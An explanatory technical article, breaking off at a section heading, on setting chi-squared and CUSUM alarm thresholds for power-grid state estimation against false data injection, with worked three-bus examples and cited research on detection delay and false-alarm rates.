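# Setting chi-squared and CUSUM alarm thresholds when the attacker adapts: false data injection in power grids

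## How a control room estimates the state of a grid and checks its meters

A power grid's control centre continually receives meter readings and uses them to estimate how electricity is flowing through the network. Software compares the readings with a physical model of the grid and raises an alarm when the mismatch passes a threshold. Engineers designed this check to catch broken meters and faulty communication links, and they set the threshold from the statistics of ordinary measurement noise. False data injection is the deliberate falsification of these readings. An attacker who knows how the check works can choose false values to try to avoid the alarm, so a threshold based on ordinary noise may be less effective against them.

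The right alarm threshold depends partly on the test. The chi-squared test checks the readings from a single moment, while CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds up small mismatches over many moments. Both use the residual, which comes from a calculation called state estimation.

### Meters, states and the model that links them

The buses of a grid are the points, mostly in substations, where lines, generators and customers connect. Meters measure the power entering or leaving the grid at a bus, the power flowing along a line and the size of the voltage. A telemetry system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) carries the readings to the control centre. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2021), a proposal to write the Texas grid operator's metering standards into its main rulebook, sets a maximum of ten seconds between updates.

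Operators use the readings to estimate the state of the grid, which is the size and angle of the voltage at every bus. The angle describes how far the alternating voltage at one bus runs ahead of the voltage at another. Power flows from the bus that is ahead to the bus that is behind, so operators who know all the voltages and the properties of the lines can calculate every flow in the network. Ordinary SCADA meters do not record angles, so software has to infer them.

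Anjan Bose's foreword to Vinnakota and Nuthalapati's *Experiences on Use of State Estimator in Power System Operations* (2024) recounts that in the mid-1960s, engineers tried to solve the grid's equations directly from live measurements. The computers found no solution because noisy readings do not fit the equations exactly. Bose credits Fred Schweppe of MIT with seeing that the task was to estimate the voltages that best fit the readings in the least-squares sense. This problem always had a solution, which improved as engineers added voltage and line-flow measurements.

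Much of what a control room computes now starts from the state estimate. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) lists among its uses economic dispatch, which divides production among power plants at least cost, and contingency analysis, which simulates the failure of one line or generator after another to see whether the rest of the grid would cope. MISO is a grid operator whose area spans 15 US states and a Canadian province. Its slides *Synchrophasor Data and State Estimation* (2015) describe a model with 54,433 buses that took in 289,491 data points. The estimator ran every 60 seconds, and the software tested about 12,000 possible failures every four minutes.

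According to *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions* (2021), a study by NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, control centres reported 103 losses of the estimator or of contingency analysis from 2018 to 2020. No loss of control-room software in those years cut off any customers. This record is milder than Vinnakota and Nuthalapati's claim that grid operations almost come to a standstill when the estimator fails. Staff notice when the estimator stops and can work around it, but they have no reason to work around a wrong estimate that passes its checks.

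Write z for the list of m readings and x for the list of n states. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, the work that introduced these attacks, relate the two through a simplified linear model:

z = Hx + e

Here e is the list of measurement errors. H is a table of fixed numbers, with one row per meter and one column per state, determined by the layout of the grid and the properties of its lines. Engineers call this the DC model, although the grid carries alternating current. It ignores differences in voltage magnitude, so the angles are the only states, and the flow on a line equals the angle difference between its two ends divided by the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current). Only angle differences matter, so one bus serves as the reference, with angle zero. The errors are usually assumed to be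 independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a known standard deviation σᵢ for meter i.

The full AC model also includes voltage magnitudes among its states. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) gives the total as 2N − 1 unknowns for N buses. The readings depend on the states through a nonlinear function, z = h(x) + e, so the estimator has to solve for the states by repeated approximation. Liu and colleagues caution that the DC model loses accuracy on large grids. A result proved in the DC model therefore needs rechecking before anyone applies it to a real control centre.

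### The residual, and why spare meters matter

Because every meter errs a little, no set of angles reproduces all the readings. The estimator looks for the x that makes the weighted sum of squared mismatches,

Σ (zᵢ − (Hx)ᵢ)² / σᵢ²,

as small as possible. Dividing by σᵢ² gives a precise meter more weight than a noisy one. In the DC model the solution has a closed formula, x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, where W is a diagonal matrix with the values 1/σᵢ² along its diagonal. Multiplying the estimate x̂ by H gives the readings that perfect meters would have produced in that state. The residual is the difference between the readings received and the readings predicted:

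r = z − Hx̂

The chi-squared test compares the minimized weighted sum of squared residuals, J = Σ rᵢ²/σᵢ², with a threshold. Liu and colleagues write the test using the unweighted length of r. When all meters are equally noisy, the squared length and J differ only by a constant factor.

The readings that the physics of the grid allows form a flat surface, the measurement manifold, inside the much larger space of all possible lists of m numbers. Least squares finds the point on this surface nearest to the actual readings, measuring distance in units of meter noise. The difference between the actual readings and that point is r, the part of the readings that no state can explain. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (2026) notes that a change along the surface does not change r. The best-known false data attacks exploit this.

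Readings can disagree with the estimated state only when there are more readings than unknowns. Suppose a grid has two unknown angles and two meters whose readings determine them. Some pair of angles then fits any two readings exactly, so r is zero and the check can't detect even a badly wrong reading. Each additional meter adds one condition that accurate readings must satisfy, up to noise, so m readings and n states leave m − n independent conditions, the degrees of freedom of the check. *Distribution System State Estimation*, a page on the open energy-data site OpenEI, defines redundancy as the ratio of measurements to unknowns and explains that a ratio above one makes it possible to filter out errors.

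Operators write redundant metering into their rules. ERCOT's *State Estimator and Telemetry Standards* (2013) provides for enough meters at monitored substations that a flow remains observable after the loss of any single pair of measurements. The standards also treat some mismatch between meters and estimates as normal. On equipment above 100 kilovolts, the metered and estimated flows must agree to within 10 megawatts or 10 per cent of the emergency rating, whichever is greater, in 99.5 per cent of a month's samples. ERCOT reports equipment that fails this test to its owner for repair. It also checks meters without using the estimator. The flows into and out of a bus should cancel, and ERCOT raises an alarm when their sum exceeds 5 megawatts or 5 per cent of the largest line rating there, whichever is greater.

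In the DC model with a meter on every line, the spare conditions come from closed loops. Angle differences around a loop must add up to zero because the path ends where it began. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) build a detector on this fact in *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* and point out that a network without loops offers no such check.

### Three buses in a triangle

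A three-bus grid, the smallest with a loop, is enough to show most of what follows. Lines of reactance 1 join buses 1, 2 and 3 in a triangle. Bus 1 is the reference, so the states are the angles θ₂ and θ₃, and n = 2. Three meters measure the flows from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 1 to 3, so m = 3. Each has noise of standard deviation σ = 0.01 in the normalised units power engineers use, where 0.01 typically stands for one megawatt.

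The noise-free flows are the angle differences:

- flow 1-2 = −θ₂
- flow 2-3 = θ₂ − θ₃
- flow 1-3 = −θ₃

Adding the first two gives the third, so correct readings satisfy z₁₂ + z₂₃ − z₁₃ = 0, apart from noise, whatever the angles are. We write w for the actual value of that sum. Since m − n = 1, this equation is the only condition the readings have to meet, and w contains all the evidence of a fault available in this grid.

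Weighted least squares spreads w evenly over the three meters, so the residuals are w/3, w/3 and −w/3. Squaring them, dividing by σ² and adding gives

J = 3 (w/3)² / σ² = w² / (3σ²).

Ordinary meter noise puts three independent errors into w, each with variance σ², so w has variance 3σ² and a standard deviation of about 0.017. The denominator of J is this variance, so J is the square of the number of standard deviations between w and zero.

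Suppose the true flows are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30, and the meters read 0.207, 0.095 and 0.296. Then w = 0.006, each residual is 0.002 in size, and J = 0.12, which is unremarkable. The estimated flows are 0.205, 0.093 and 0.298, and the first two add up exactly to the third. On average, the fit also removes a third of the noise variance from each flow, which is why operators wanted it.

If the meter on line 2-3 breaks and reads 0.185, the sum w jumps to 0.096 and J to 30.7. This clearly warrants an alarm, but the residuals are all 0.032 in size, so they don't identify the faulty meter. In a larger grid with more loops, the residuals usually differ, and Liu and colleagues describe the traditional remedy: remove the reading with the largest normalised residual, estimate again, and repeat until the test passes.

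### False alarms, missed detections and delay

A J of 0.12 is easy to tell apart from a J of 30.7, but values between them can be ambiguous. If all three meters work properly and have errors of +0.015, +0.015 and −0.015, each only one and a half standard deviations, the errors reinforce one another, so w is 0.045 and J is 6.75. If instead the meter on line 2-3 is broken and reads 0.03 too high, noise of −0.01 on line 1-2 and +0.01 on line 1-3 partly cancels the fault, so w is 0.01 and J is 0.33. Any threshold low enough to detect the broken meter would also raise a false alarm in the first case.

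The false-alarm rate α is the share of checks that raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. A missed detection occurs when something is wrong but the check raises no alarm. Raising the threshold lowers α but increases missed detections. Designers start from α because the operator can fix it in advance from the noise alone, whereas the rate of missed detections depends on what has gone wrong and by how much.

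A control room repeats the check all day, so how often false alarms occur also matters. The mean time between false alarms, T, is the average number of checks from one false alarm to the next. When the test treats each moment separately and the noise is independent from one check to the next, T is 1/α. At one check a minute, the pace of MISO's estimator, α = 0.01 would mean a false alarm every 100 minutes on average, often enough that operators will start to ignore them.

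Detection delay is the number of checks between the start of a fault or attack and the first alarm. If a steady fault has a 20 per cent chance of triggering the alarm at each check, the alarm comes on the fifth check on average. Increasing T lengthens the delay, just as reducing false alarms increases misses. A test that accumulates evidence over successive checks can detect small, lasting faults sooner for the same T.

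### What the attacker knows

All of these quantities describe faults, which do not react to the threshold. An adaptive attacker knows or learns the detector, including its threshold, and adjusts to it. Security analysis normally starts by assuming such an attacker, a habit that comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas concludes that every secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

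An alarm threshold is a poor secret because it is easy to guess and hard to change. Textbooks give the formula, and the false-alarm probability α is often a round figure such as 0.05. If the threshold leaks, an operator cannot move it far without causing more false alarms or missing more faults.

Keeping the grid model H secret makes an attack harder, but nobody can say with confidence by how much. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker needs to know the current configuration of the network, which changes with maintenance and outages and is normally available only inside control centres. The attacker also needs a way to alter readings from protected sites, and they call neither requirement trivial. On the first requirement, Li and colleagues describe several families of methods that reconstruct the measurement model from past readings, without access to the operator's files. They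 add that operators themselves may lack an accurate, up-to-date model.

The assumption of a fully informed attacker is useful because it is pessimistic. Any limit on the damage this attacker can do also holds for an attacker with the same access to meters and less knowledge. In the triangle, the fully informed attacker knows H, σ and the operator's limit on J.

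## The chi-squared test and its threshold

When nothing is wrong, J follows a chi-squared distribution, called its null distribution. The operator chooses a false-alarm rate α and can then look up the threshold η for J in published tables.

### Why J follows a chi-squared distribution

Substituting z = Hx + e into the formula for the residual makes the true state x cancel, which leaves

r = (I − K)e, with K = H(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW,

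where I is the identity matrix. Salehi Dobakhshari, Terzija and Azizi (2022), in *Normalized Deleted Residual Test for Identifying Interacting Bad Data*, call I − K the residual sensitivity matrix, since its entries give the share of each meter's error that reaches each residual. It does not depend on x. In the DC model the residual therefore has the same null distribution at a quiet hour as at peak demand, and one threshold serves both.

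Dividing each meter's error by its standard deviation σᵢ turns the errors into m independent standard normal variables. In these units, the residual is the perpendicular from the readings to the measurement manifold, which has n dimensions, so the residual lies in the remaining m − n. Independent standard normal errors spread equally in every direction, so they keep the same distribution when the axes are rotated to put n of them along the manifold and m − n perpendicular to it. Errors along the manifold don't change the residual, so J is the sum of the squares of the other m − n errors. By definition, this sum has a chi-squared distribution with k = m − n degrees of freedom. Its mean is k and its standard deviation is √(2k).

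*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) uses the same statistic for control systems that forecast each reading with a Kalman filter, an estimator that updates its previous estimate with each new set of readings. The number of degrees of freedom then equals the number of sensors, because the filter makes its forecast before the readings arrive and so uses none of them.

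The threshold η is the value that J exceeds with probability α when nothing is wrong. *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (Hashemi, Verdugo German and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula, which for a control room's static estimate becomes η = 2P⁻¹(1 − α, (m − n)/2), where P⁻¹ is the inverse of the regularised lower incomplete gamma function, included in most software. Oracle's *Bad Data Detection*, a documentation page for its state-estimation software, gives an example with 500 degrees of freedom and α = 5 per cent. The threshold is about 553, so a J of 480 passes and a J of 610 raises suspicion.

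The triangle has one degree of freedom, so J is the square of a standard normal variable. The absolute value of such a variable exceeds 1.96 5 per cent of the time and 2.58 1 per cent of the time. Squaring these values gives η = 3.84 at α = 5 per cent and η = 6.63 at α = 1 per cent.

### How large an error gets past the threshold

If the noise is zero, an error of size a in one of the triangle's meters makes w equal to a and J equal to a²/(3σ²). J then stays within a threshold of 3.84 for errors up to about 3.4σ, and within 6.63 for errors up to about 4.5σ. With σ at one megawatt, a meter can be wrong by about 3.4 or 4.5 megawatts before the error alone sets off the alarm.

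Once noise is included, the probability of detection, which statisticians call the power of the test, depends on the distribution of J when an error is present. J is still a sum of m − n squared normal variables, but they no longer centre on zero, and their sum follows the noncentral chi-squared distribution. The distribution has one extra parameter, the noncentrality λ, which equals the value J would have without noise. For an error a in meter i,

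λ = qᵢ a²/σᵢ²,

where qᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of I − K, the fraction of the error that stays in the meter's own residual. In the triangle qᵢ is 1/3 for every meter. The chance of an alarm at a single check is then:

| Error in one meter | α = 5% (η = 3.84) | α = 1% (η = 6.63) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5% | 1% |
| 2σ | 21% | 8% |
| 3σ | 41% | 20% |
| 5σ | 82% | 62% |
| 7σ | 98% | 93% |
| 10σ | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

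Lowering α from 5 to 1 per cent halves the chance of catching a 3σ error but barely changes the chance of catching a 10σ error. A steady 3σ error would still set off the 1 per cent test about once in five checks, but an operator could easily mistake these scattered alarms for false ones. The CUSUM test in the next section adds up the evidence from one check to the next.

Handschin, Schweppe and colleagues made this calculation in *Bad Data Analysis for Power System State Estimation* (1975) for a 25-bus network with 115 readings and 49 states, which leaves 66 degrees of freedom. The power meters had a standard deviation of 2 megawatts. The test caught an error in one line-flow meter with 90 per cent probability once the error reached 20 megawatts, or 10σ. For that meter qᵢ was 0.43, so λ was 43, and the noncentral distribution with α at 5 per cent gives a power of about 91 per cent. The other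 57 per cent of the error went into the estimate, so the estimated flow on that line was wrong by about 11 megawatts if nobody removed the bad reading.

A single bad reading gets harder to detect as the grid grows, because J includes the noise of every meter. With Oracle's 500 degrees of freedom, ordinary noise moves J by about 32 in either direction. An error in a meter with the same qᵢ of 0.43 would have to be about 15σ to have the same 90 per cent chance of detection. Monticelli and Garcia (1983), in *Reliable Bad Data Processing for Real-Time State Estimation*, warned that the J test is unreliable for errors between 3 and 20 standard deviations. They proposed checking how well the most suspicious reading agrees with all the others.

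### Finding the faulty meter

Engineers pick out the suspicious reading by its normalised residual, |rᵢ|/(σᵢ√qᵢ). The denominator is the residual's standard deviation, so when nothing is wrong each normalised residual is the absolute value of a standard normal variable. Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues give 3 as the usual limit. Handschin and colleagues trace both the J test and the normalised residual to a three-part 1970 paper by Fred Schweppe, J. Wildes and D. B. Rom. Schweppe's procedure removed suspicious readings one at a time. Handschin and colleagues added a search that removes several at once, then puts them back one by one until the alarm returns. By default, Oracle's software computes J first and checks normalised residuals only if J exceeds the threshold.

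When only one meter is wrong and noise is negligible, the largest normalised residual belongs to the faulty meter. Any other meter's normalised residual equals the faulty meter's multiplied by the absolute correlation between their residuals, which is at most 1, so it cannot be larger. Ties are possible, though. In the triangle, the three residuals are perfectly correlated, so all three normalised residuals equal √J, and normalising does not help to identify the faulty meter.

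In a large grid the normalised residuals also detect a single bad reading better than J does. Suppose the grid with 500 degrees of freedom has 1,000 meters. An alarm limit of 3 would be too low, since on average about 2.7 good meters would exceed it at every check. A limit of 4.06 keeps the chance of a false alarm from any of the meters at or below 5 per cent per check. An error of about 8σ in the meter with qᵢ = 0.43 then has a 90 per cent chance of detection, while under the J test the error would have to be 15σ for the same chance. J can still do better when several readings are wrong at once or the grid model itself is faulty. Handschin and colleagues therefore recommended running J together with a test on individual residuals and raising an alarm if either exceeds its limit.

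Several wrong readings can also mislead the search for the faulty meter, especially when their errors agree with one another. Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues show this on a three-bus network with six meters. Two of the meters read 0.1 too high, one measuring the flow from bus 3 to bus 2 and the other the total power entering the grid at bus 3, so their errors still balance at the bus. The largest normalised residual, 5.8, belongs to an accurate meter at the other end of the line, while one of the faulty meters has a residual of 5.6. An operator following the usual procedure would discard a good reading and keep two bad ones. According to earlier work cited in the paper, about 10 per cent of possible error combinations in two interacting meters lead to this kind of mistake. The paper's remedy is to recompute the normalised residuals as if one suspect meter were missing, which separates the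 two errors. With the meter at bus 3 left out, the faulty flow meter's residual rises to 7.7, the largest in the network. The method assumes that bad readings interact at most in pairs. This may be reasonable for breakdowns, but an attacker can falsify more than two interacting readings.

### Readings that nothing can check

A critical measurement is a reading without which the estimator cannot work out some part of the state. Suppose the operator adds a fourth bus to the triangle, joined to bus 3 by a single line with one meter on it. The new angle θ₄ affects no other reading, so the estimator chooses θ₄ to match that meter exactly, and the residual is zero whatever the meter reads. Here qᵢ and λ are both 0. An error of 100 megawatts in the meter would not change the distribution of J, so no choice of threshold would help the test detect it.

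Meters can become critical without anyone tampering with them. If one of the triangle's three meters fails, the other two become critical and no degrees of freedom are left. In a larger grid, the same loss might affect only one area, and the total number of degrees of freedom would barely change.

The normalised residual of a critical measurement is zero divided by zero. Oracle's software marks a reading as bad, with a value of ten billion, when the calculated variance of its residual is too small. An operator should take this flag to mean that the other readings cannot confirm the reading, which may still be accurate. The lasting remedy is to add meters. Liu and colleagues cite 2006 work by Chen and Abur that used phasor measurement units, which record voltage angles directly, to make critical measurements redundant.

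### Alarms per day, and how many are real

A control room that runs the test every two minutes makes 720 checks a day. It gets about seven false alarms a day at α = 1 per cent and 36 at 5 per cent, and someone has to look at each one. In a published discussion of Handschin and colleagues' paper, three engineers from the Electricity Commission of New South Wales suggested that the system operator, once alerted, may be the person best able to identify bad data. That works only while operators still respond to alerts. *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation* (Umsonst, Ruths and Sandberg, 2021) cites a 1985 survey of anaesthetists in which 460 admitted to having deliberately switched off an alarm. Of these, 68 per cent gave too many false alarms as a reason.

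Attacks are presumably rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose that one check in 100,000 takes place during an attack and that the test catches every attack. At α = 1 per cent, 100,000 checks produce one real alarm and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 1,000 is real. At one check every two minutes, that is a single real alarm in 139 days. In general, if a fraction p of checks takes place under attack and the test has power d, the share of alarms that are real is

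pd / (pd + (1 − p)α).

Better detection hardly helps because d is already 1 in this example, but lowering α does help. For half the alarms to be real, α must fall to about one in 100,000. In the triangle this means η = 19.5, and a single meter can then be wrong by 7.6σ before its error alone reaches the threshold. The assumed attack rate is also one in 100,000. Nobody has reliable figures for how often attackers falsify grid readings, but any plausible rate leads to a similar conclusion. An alarm from the J test is weak evidence of an attack unless the operator can combine it with other information, such as a faulty meter's maintenance history or a second alarm soon afterwards.

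### When the noise or the model is not what the formula assumes

The chi-squared threshold gives the nominal false-alarm rate α only if the noise is Gaussian, its variance is known and the grid model is correct, and any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, simulated a system with two sensors and a threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms. The false alarm rate was 5 per cent with Gaussian noise and 29.81 per cent with noise from a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution, which produces extreme values more often. They attribute the rise to the wrong assumption about the noise distribution, but the shape of the distribution alone cannot account for it. If two residuals jointly follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees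 of freedom, like the simulated noise, and have exactly the assumed covariance, they exceed the threshold only about 6.4 per cent of the time. The simulated noise was probably also more variable than the detector assumed.

Errors in the assumed variance are much more damaging, particularly in a large grid. If every meter is 5 per cent noisier than its stated σᵢ, the triangle's false-alarm rate rises from 5 to about 6 per cent. In a grid with 500 degrees of freedom, the same discrepancy raises it to about 47 per cent, because small excesses in hundreds of terms add up in J. If operators instead overstate every σᵢ by 5 per cent, the larger grid's false-alarm rate falls to about 0.05 per cent, but only because the test has become less sensitive.

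A wrong model can raise J while every meter is accurate. Handschin and colleagues distinguish parameter errors, such as a wrong value for a line's properties, from structural errors, such as a line that the model treats as connected when it is switched out. Suppose the true reactance of line 1-3 in the triangle is 1.1 but the model uses 1. With the angles that gave flows of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30, the third flow is really 0.273, so w is 0.027 before any noise. The 5 per cent test raises an alarm at about 35 per cent of checks. Doubling the angles doubles w and raises the alarm rate to 88 per cent. Alarms from a model error therefore tend to cluster when lines carry heavy loads. Averaging more meters does not remove them, because the error does not vary at random.

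### Thresholds that assume less

If the shape of the noise distribution is unknown, an operator can still set the threshold from the mean of J, which is m − n for any zero-mean noise with the assumed covariance. Because J is never negative, it exceeds a value η in at most a fraction (m − n)/η of checks. Setting this fraction equal to α gives η = (m − n)/α. Renganathan and colleagues derive this rule for detectors with a Kalman filter, where the number of sensors replaces m − n. They call it distributionally robust because the limit on false alarms holds for every noise distribution with that mean and covariance.

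The robust threshold is much higher than the standard one. In the triangle, η rises from 3.84 to 20 at α = 5 per cent and from 6.63 to 100 at 1 per cent. Ignoring noise, the largest single-meter error that passes grows from 3.4σ to 7.7σ at 5 per cent and from 4.5σ to 17σ at 1 per cent. With Oracle's 500 degrees of freedom, the threshold at 5 per cent would be 10,000 instead of 553. In the simulation with two sensors, the robust threshold was 40, against 5.99 for the standard one. It produced no false alarms with Gaussian noise and 0.83 per cent with the heavy-tailed noise, far below the permitted 5 per cent. Renganathan and colleagues acknowledge that this gap gives an attacker more room, and suggest that additional knowledge, for example that the noise is symmetric, would justify a lower threshold. The rule also needs the right covariance. If every σᵢ is really 1.5 times its stated value,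 the mean of J is 2.25 times larger, and the guaranteed limit on false alarms rises from 5 to about 11 per cent.

An operator with good records can set the threshold without a noise model. Umsonst and colleagues use past values of the test statistic, collected when nothing was wrong. For α = 5 per cent, the operator sorts these values and takes the one that 95 per cent of them do not exceed. Because the sample is finite, the false-alarm rate will differ somewhat from 5 per cent. Umsonst and colleagues calculate how many independent samples keep it between 4 and 6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, for any continuous null distribution. A bound on the entire distribution requires 18,460 samples. Using only the mean and variance of the false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold reduces the number to 4,239, and using a close approximation to that rate's exact distribution reduces it to 2,180.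 At one check every two minutes, 2,180 samples take about three days.

For the triangle with Gaussian noise, a false-alarm rate between 4 and 6 per cent corresponds to a threshold between 4.22 and 3.54, far below the robust rule's 20. Setting a low false-alarm rate precisely takes longer. By the same formula, fixing α at 1 per cent to within a tenth of a percentage point takes 41,800 samples, or 58 days. The method works for any statistic that does not depend on the threshold, so it also suits trained detectors, whose null distribution usually has no formula.

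Umsonst and colleagues tested the minimum sample size by repeating the procedure 1,000 times on simulated data. The false-alarm rate fell outside the 4 to 6 per cent range in 4.2 per cent of trials for a chi-squared statistic and 2.4 per cent for a very heavy-tailed one, both within the promised limit of 5 per cent. When each sample depended strongly on the one before, the rate fell outside that range in 34.1 per cent of trials. They avoided this by drawing samples at random from a longer record, which brought failures back below 5 per cent on data from a small laboratory rig with two heaters. How long the record must be is still an open question.

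In a control room, the null distribution also changes over time. When a meter drops out, m − n falls by one. The chi-squared formula adjusts at once, but a threshold taken from old samples does not. The grid will also go through outages, repairs and seasonal changes during the 58 days of collection. The samples must be free of attacks as well, because an attacker who falsifies readings during collection can inflate J and so raise the operator's threshold.

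## The CUSUM test, which adds up small deviations over time

In the triangle, a steady 1σ error in one meter raises the alarm rate of the 1 per cent chi-squared test to only about 2.4 per cent, so an operator would need a long record of alarms to notice the difference. CUSUM catches such errors sooner by adding up the deviations over time.

### Page's recursion

E. S. Page proposed the test in 1954, in a paper on continuous inspection. Let X be some number the control room computes at each check, f₀ its distribution when nothing is wrong, and f₁ its distribution during a fault. The ratio f₁(X)/f₀(X) measures how much better the fault explains the value than ordinary noise does. CUSUM adds up the logarithms of these ratios,

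Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + ln[f₁(Xₖ)/f₀(Xₖ)]), with S₀ = 0,

and raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Ordinary readings have negative logarithms on average and pull S down. The maximum stops S at zero, because otherwise a long quiet period would leave a large negative balance that a later fault would have to work off.

In the triangle, the natural choice for X is w divided by its standard deviation, √3σ, which gives a standard normal variable. If the fault is a steady error of 0.87σ in one meter, or less than a megawatt, it shifts the mean of X by half a standard deviation, and the logarithm of the ratio is 0.5X − 0.125. If four successive values of X are 1.2, −0.4, −1.0 and 0.9, S takes the values 0.475, 0.15, 0 and 0.325.

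The speed of detection depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average value of the log ratio during the fault:

D = ∫ f₁(x) ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)] dx.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For a normal variable whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2, which is 0.125 here. Before the fault, the log ratio averages −0.125, so S stays near zero. During the fault, S rises by an average of 0.125 per check.

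### Why the threshold is ln T

Setting h = ln T guarantees a mean time between false alarms of at least T. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, gives his 1971 argument for this bound. In it, a test starts at one particular check and multiplies the likelihood ratios from there on. When nothing is wrong, each ratio has an average of 1, because ∫ f₀ · (f₁/f₀) dx = ∫ f₁ dx = 1, so the product's expected next value equals its present value. A non-negative quantity with this property that starts at 1 has at most a 1/T chance of ever reaching T.

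CUSUM amounts to starting a new test at every check and raising an alarm as soon as any of the products reaches T, which happens when S reaches ln T. Over a long quiet period, at most one in T starting points leads to a product that ever reaches T. Each false alarm requires at least one new starting point of this kind, so false alarms occur no more than once in T checks on average.

During a fault, S climbs by D per check, so it takes about (ln T)/D checks to reach the threshold. Lengthening the interval between false alarms therefore adds little delay. With a shift of half a standard deviation, for example, doubling T adds about five and a half checks.

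Lorden also proved that no test can do much better. He measured delay in the worst case, with the fault starting at the least favourable moment and after the least favourable readings. As T grows, every test with a mean time between false alarms of at least T has a worst-case delay of at least about (ln T)/D. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure for any T, provided h is set so that the mean time between false alarms equals T. Both proofs assume that the readings are independent and the designer knows f₁, the distribution after the change.

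Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) report in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that the single-sample test maximises the chance of catching a change at the first affected check. This is a reason to run the J test alongside CUSUM for large, sudden errors.

### A week between false alarms

If T = 10,000, about a week at one check a minute, and the shift is half a standard deviation, the CUSUM threshold is ln 10,000 = 9.21 and the estimated delay is 9.21/0.125, or about 74 checks. A one-sided single-sample test with the same T raises an alarm when X exceeds 3.72. During the shift, this happens about once in 1,550 checks, so the test takes about 26 hours to detect the shift, compared with about an hour and a quarter for CUSUM.

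The figure of 74 is an approximation and a little pessimistic. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, solved the equations for T and the delay numerically and found that h = 6.56 is enough for T = 10,000, with a mean delay of 48.6 checks. By extrapolation from their results, a threshold of 9.21 would give a T of about 140,000 and a delay of about 70. The table compares the mean delays at T = 10,000, with each CUSUM designed for the shift in its row.

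| Shift of the mean | CUSUM, (ln T)/D | CUSUM, numerical solution | Single-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,842 | 605 | 6,760 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 74 | 49 | 1,550 |
| 1 standard deviation | 18 | 15 | 305 |

CUSUM's advantage shrinks as errors grow. At a shift of three standard deviations, the single-sample test needs only about four checks to raise the alarm. Individual delays vary widely around their mean. Xie and colleagues plot one simulated run with a shift of 0.1 in which CUSUM, with a threshold of 2, raised the alarm after 60 checks. For almost the same threshold, Moustakides and colleagues give a mean delay of 243 checks.

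### When the designer guesses the wrong shift

A CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.5 adds 0.5X − 0.125 at every check, whatever the real shift is. If the mean of X moves by only 0.25, the average addition is zero and S wanders without a trend. If it moves by less, S tends to fall. The following detection times assume T stays at 10,000 and use a standard approximation that Moustakides and colleagues call fairly accurate for small shifts. A real shift of 1 takes about 18 checks to detect, close to the best possible 15. A real shift of 0.1 takes about 1,500 checks instead of the best possible 605. A negative shift would keep S near zero almost indefinitely, so an operator needs a second CUSUM to detect it. An attacker, unlike a broken meter, can choose a shift that the design detects slowly.

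Lorden's remedy was to compute S for every possible shift above some minimum size and use the largest value. For the common families of distributions he studied, this still achieves a delay of about (ln T)/D for whichever shift occurs, although the threshold has to be somewhat higher than ln T. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, extend the lower limit on delay to cases where neither distribution is known exactly. They replace D with the smallest divergence between the distribution after the change and any distribution that counts as normal. They also show that a test can reach this limit when the readings stay within fixed bounds and the change affects their mean. The delay can therefore still grow logarithmically with T when the attack is uncertain, but the designer has to define what counts as normal.

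### Adding up J instead

Murguia and Ruths avoid the question of f₁ altogether. They argue that an attacker can produce any sequence of readings, including one whose statistics keep changing, and that a detector built on assumed attack statistics may miss many attacks. Their CUSUM adds up the chi-squared statistic:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + Jₖ − b).

When S exceeds h, the detector raises an alarm and S returns to zero. The bias b keeps S from drifting upward when there is no attack, as the negative logarithms did in Page's version.

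The choice of b still implies a guess about the attack. If an attack multiplies the variance of every residual by c, the log-likelihood ratio is proportional to J − b, where b is the mean of J times c ln c/(c − 1). Setting b 5 per cent above the mean therefore gives the ideal test for an attack that raises the variance by about 10 per cent, while setting it at twice the mean suits an attack that raises the variance almost fivefold.

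Using J instead of X also slows detection, because squaring the residuals discards their direction. In the triangle, a shift of half a standard deviation has a D of 0.125 when the test uses X and 0.0136 when it uses J. By the (ln T)/D formula, even the best test on J would need about 680 checks to detect the shift, compared with 74 with X.

The loss is much greater in a large grid. For a small error, D falls from λ/2 to about λ²/(4k), where λ is the noncentrality and k the number of degrees of freedom. In the grid with 500 degrees of freedom, a CUSUM on the normalised residual of the meter with qᵢ = 0.43 would detect a steady 3σ error in that meter in about five checks, while a CUSUM on J would need several hundred. The operator does not know in advance which meter will fail, but can run two CUSUMs for each of the 1,000 meters, one per direction. To keep the same overall T, h must rise by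 ln 2,000, or 7.6, which lengthens the detection delay from about five checks to about nine.

### Setting the bias

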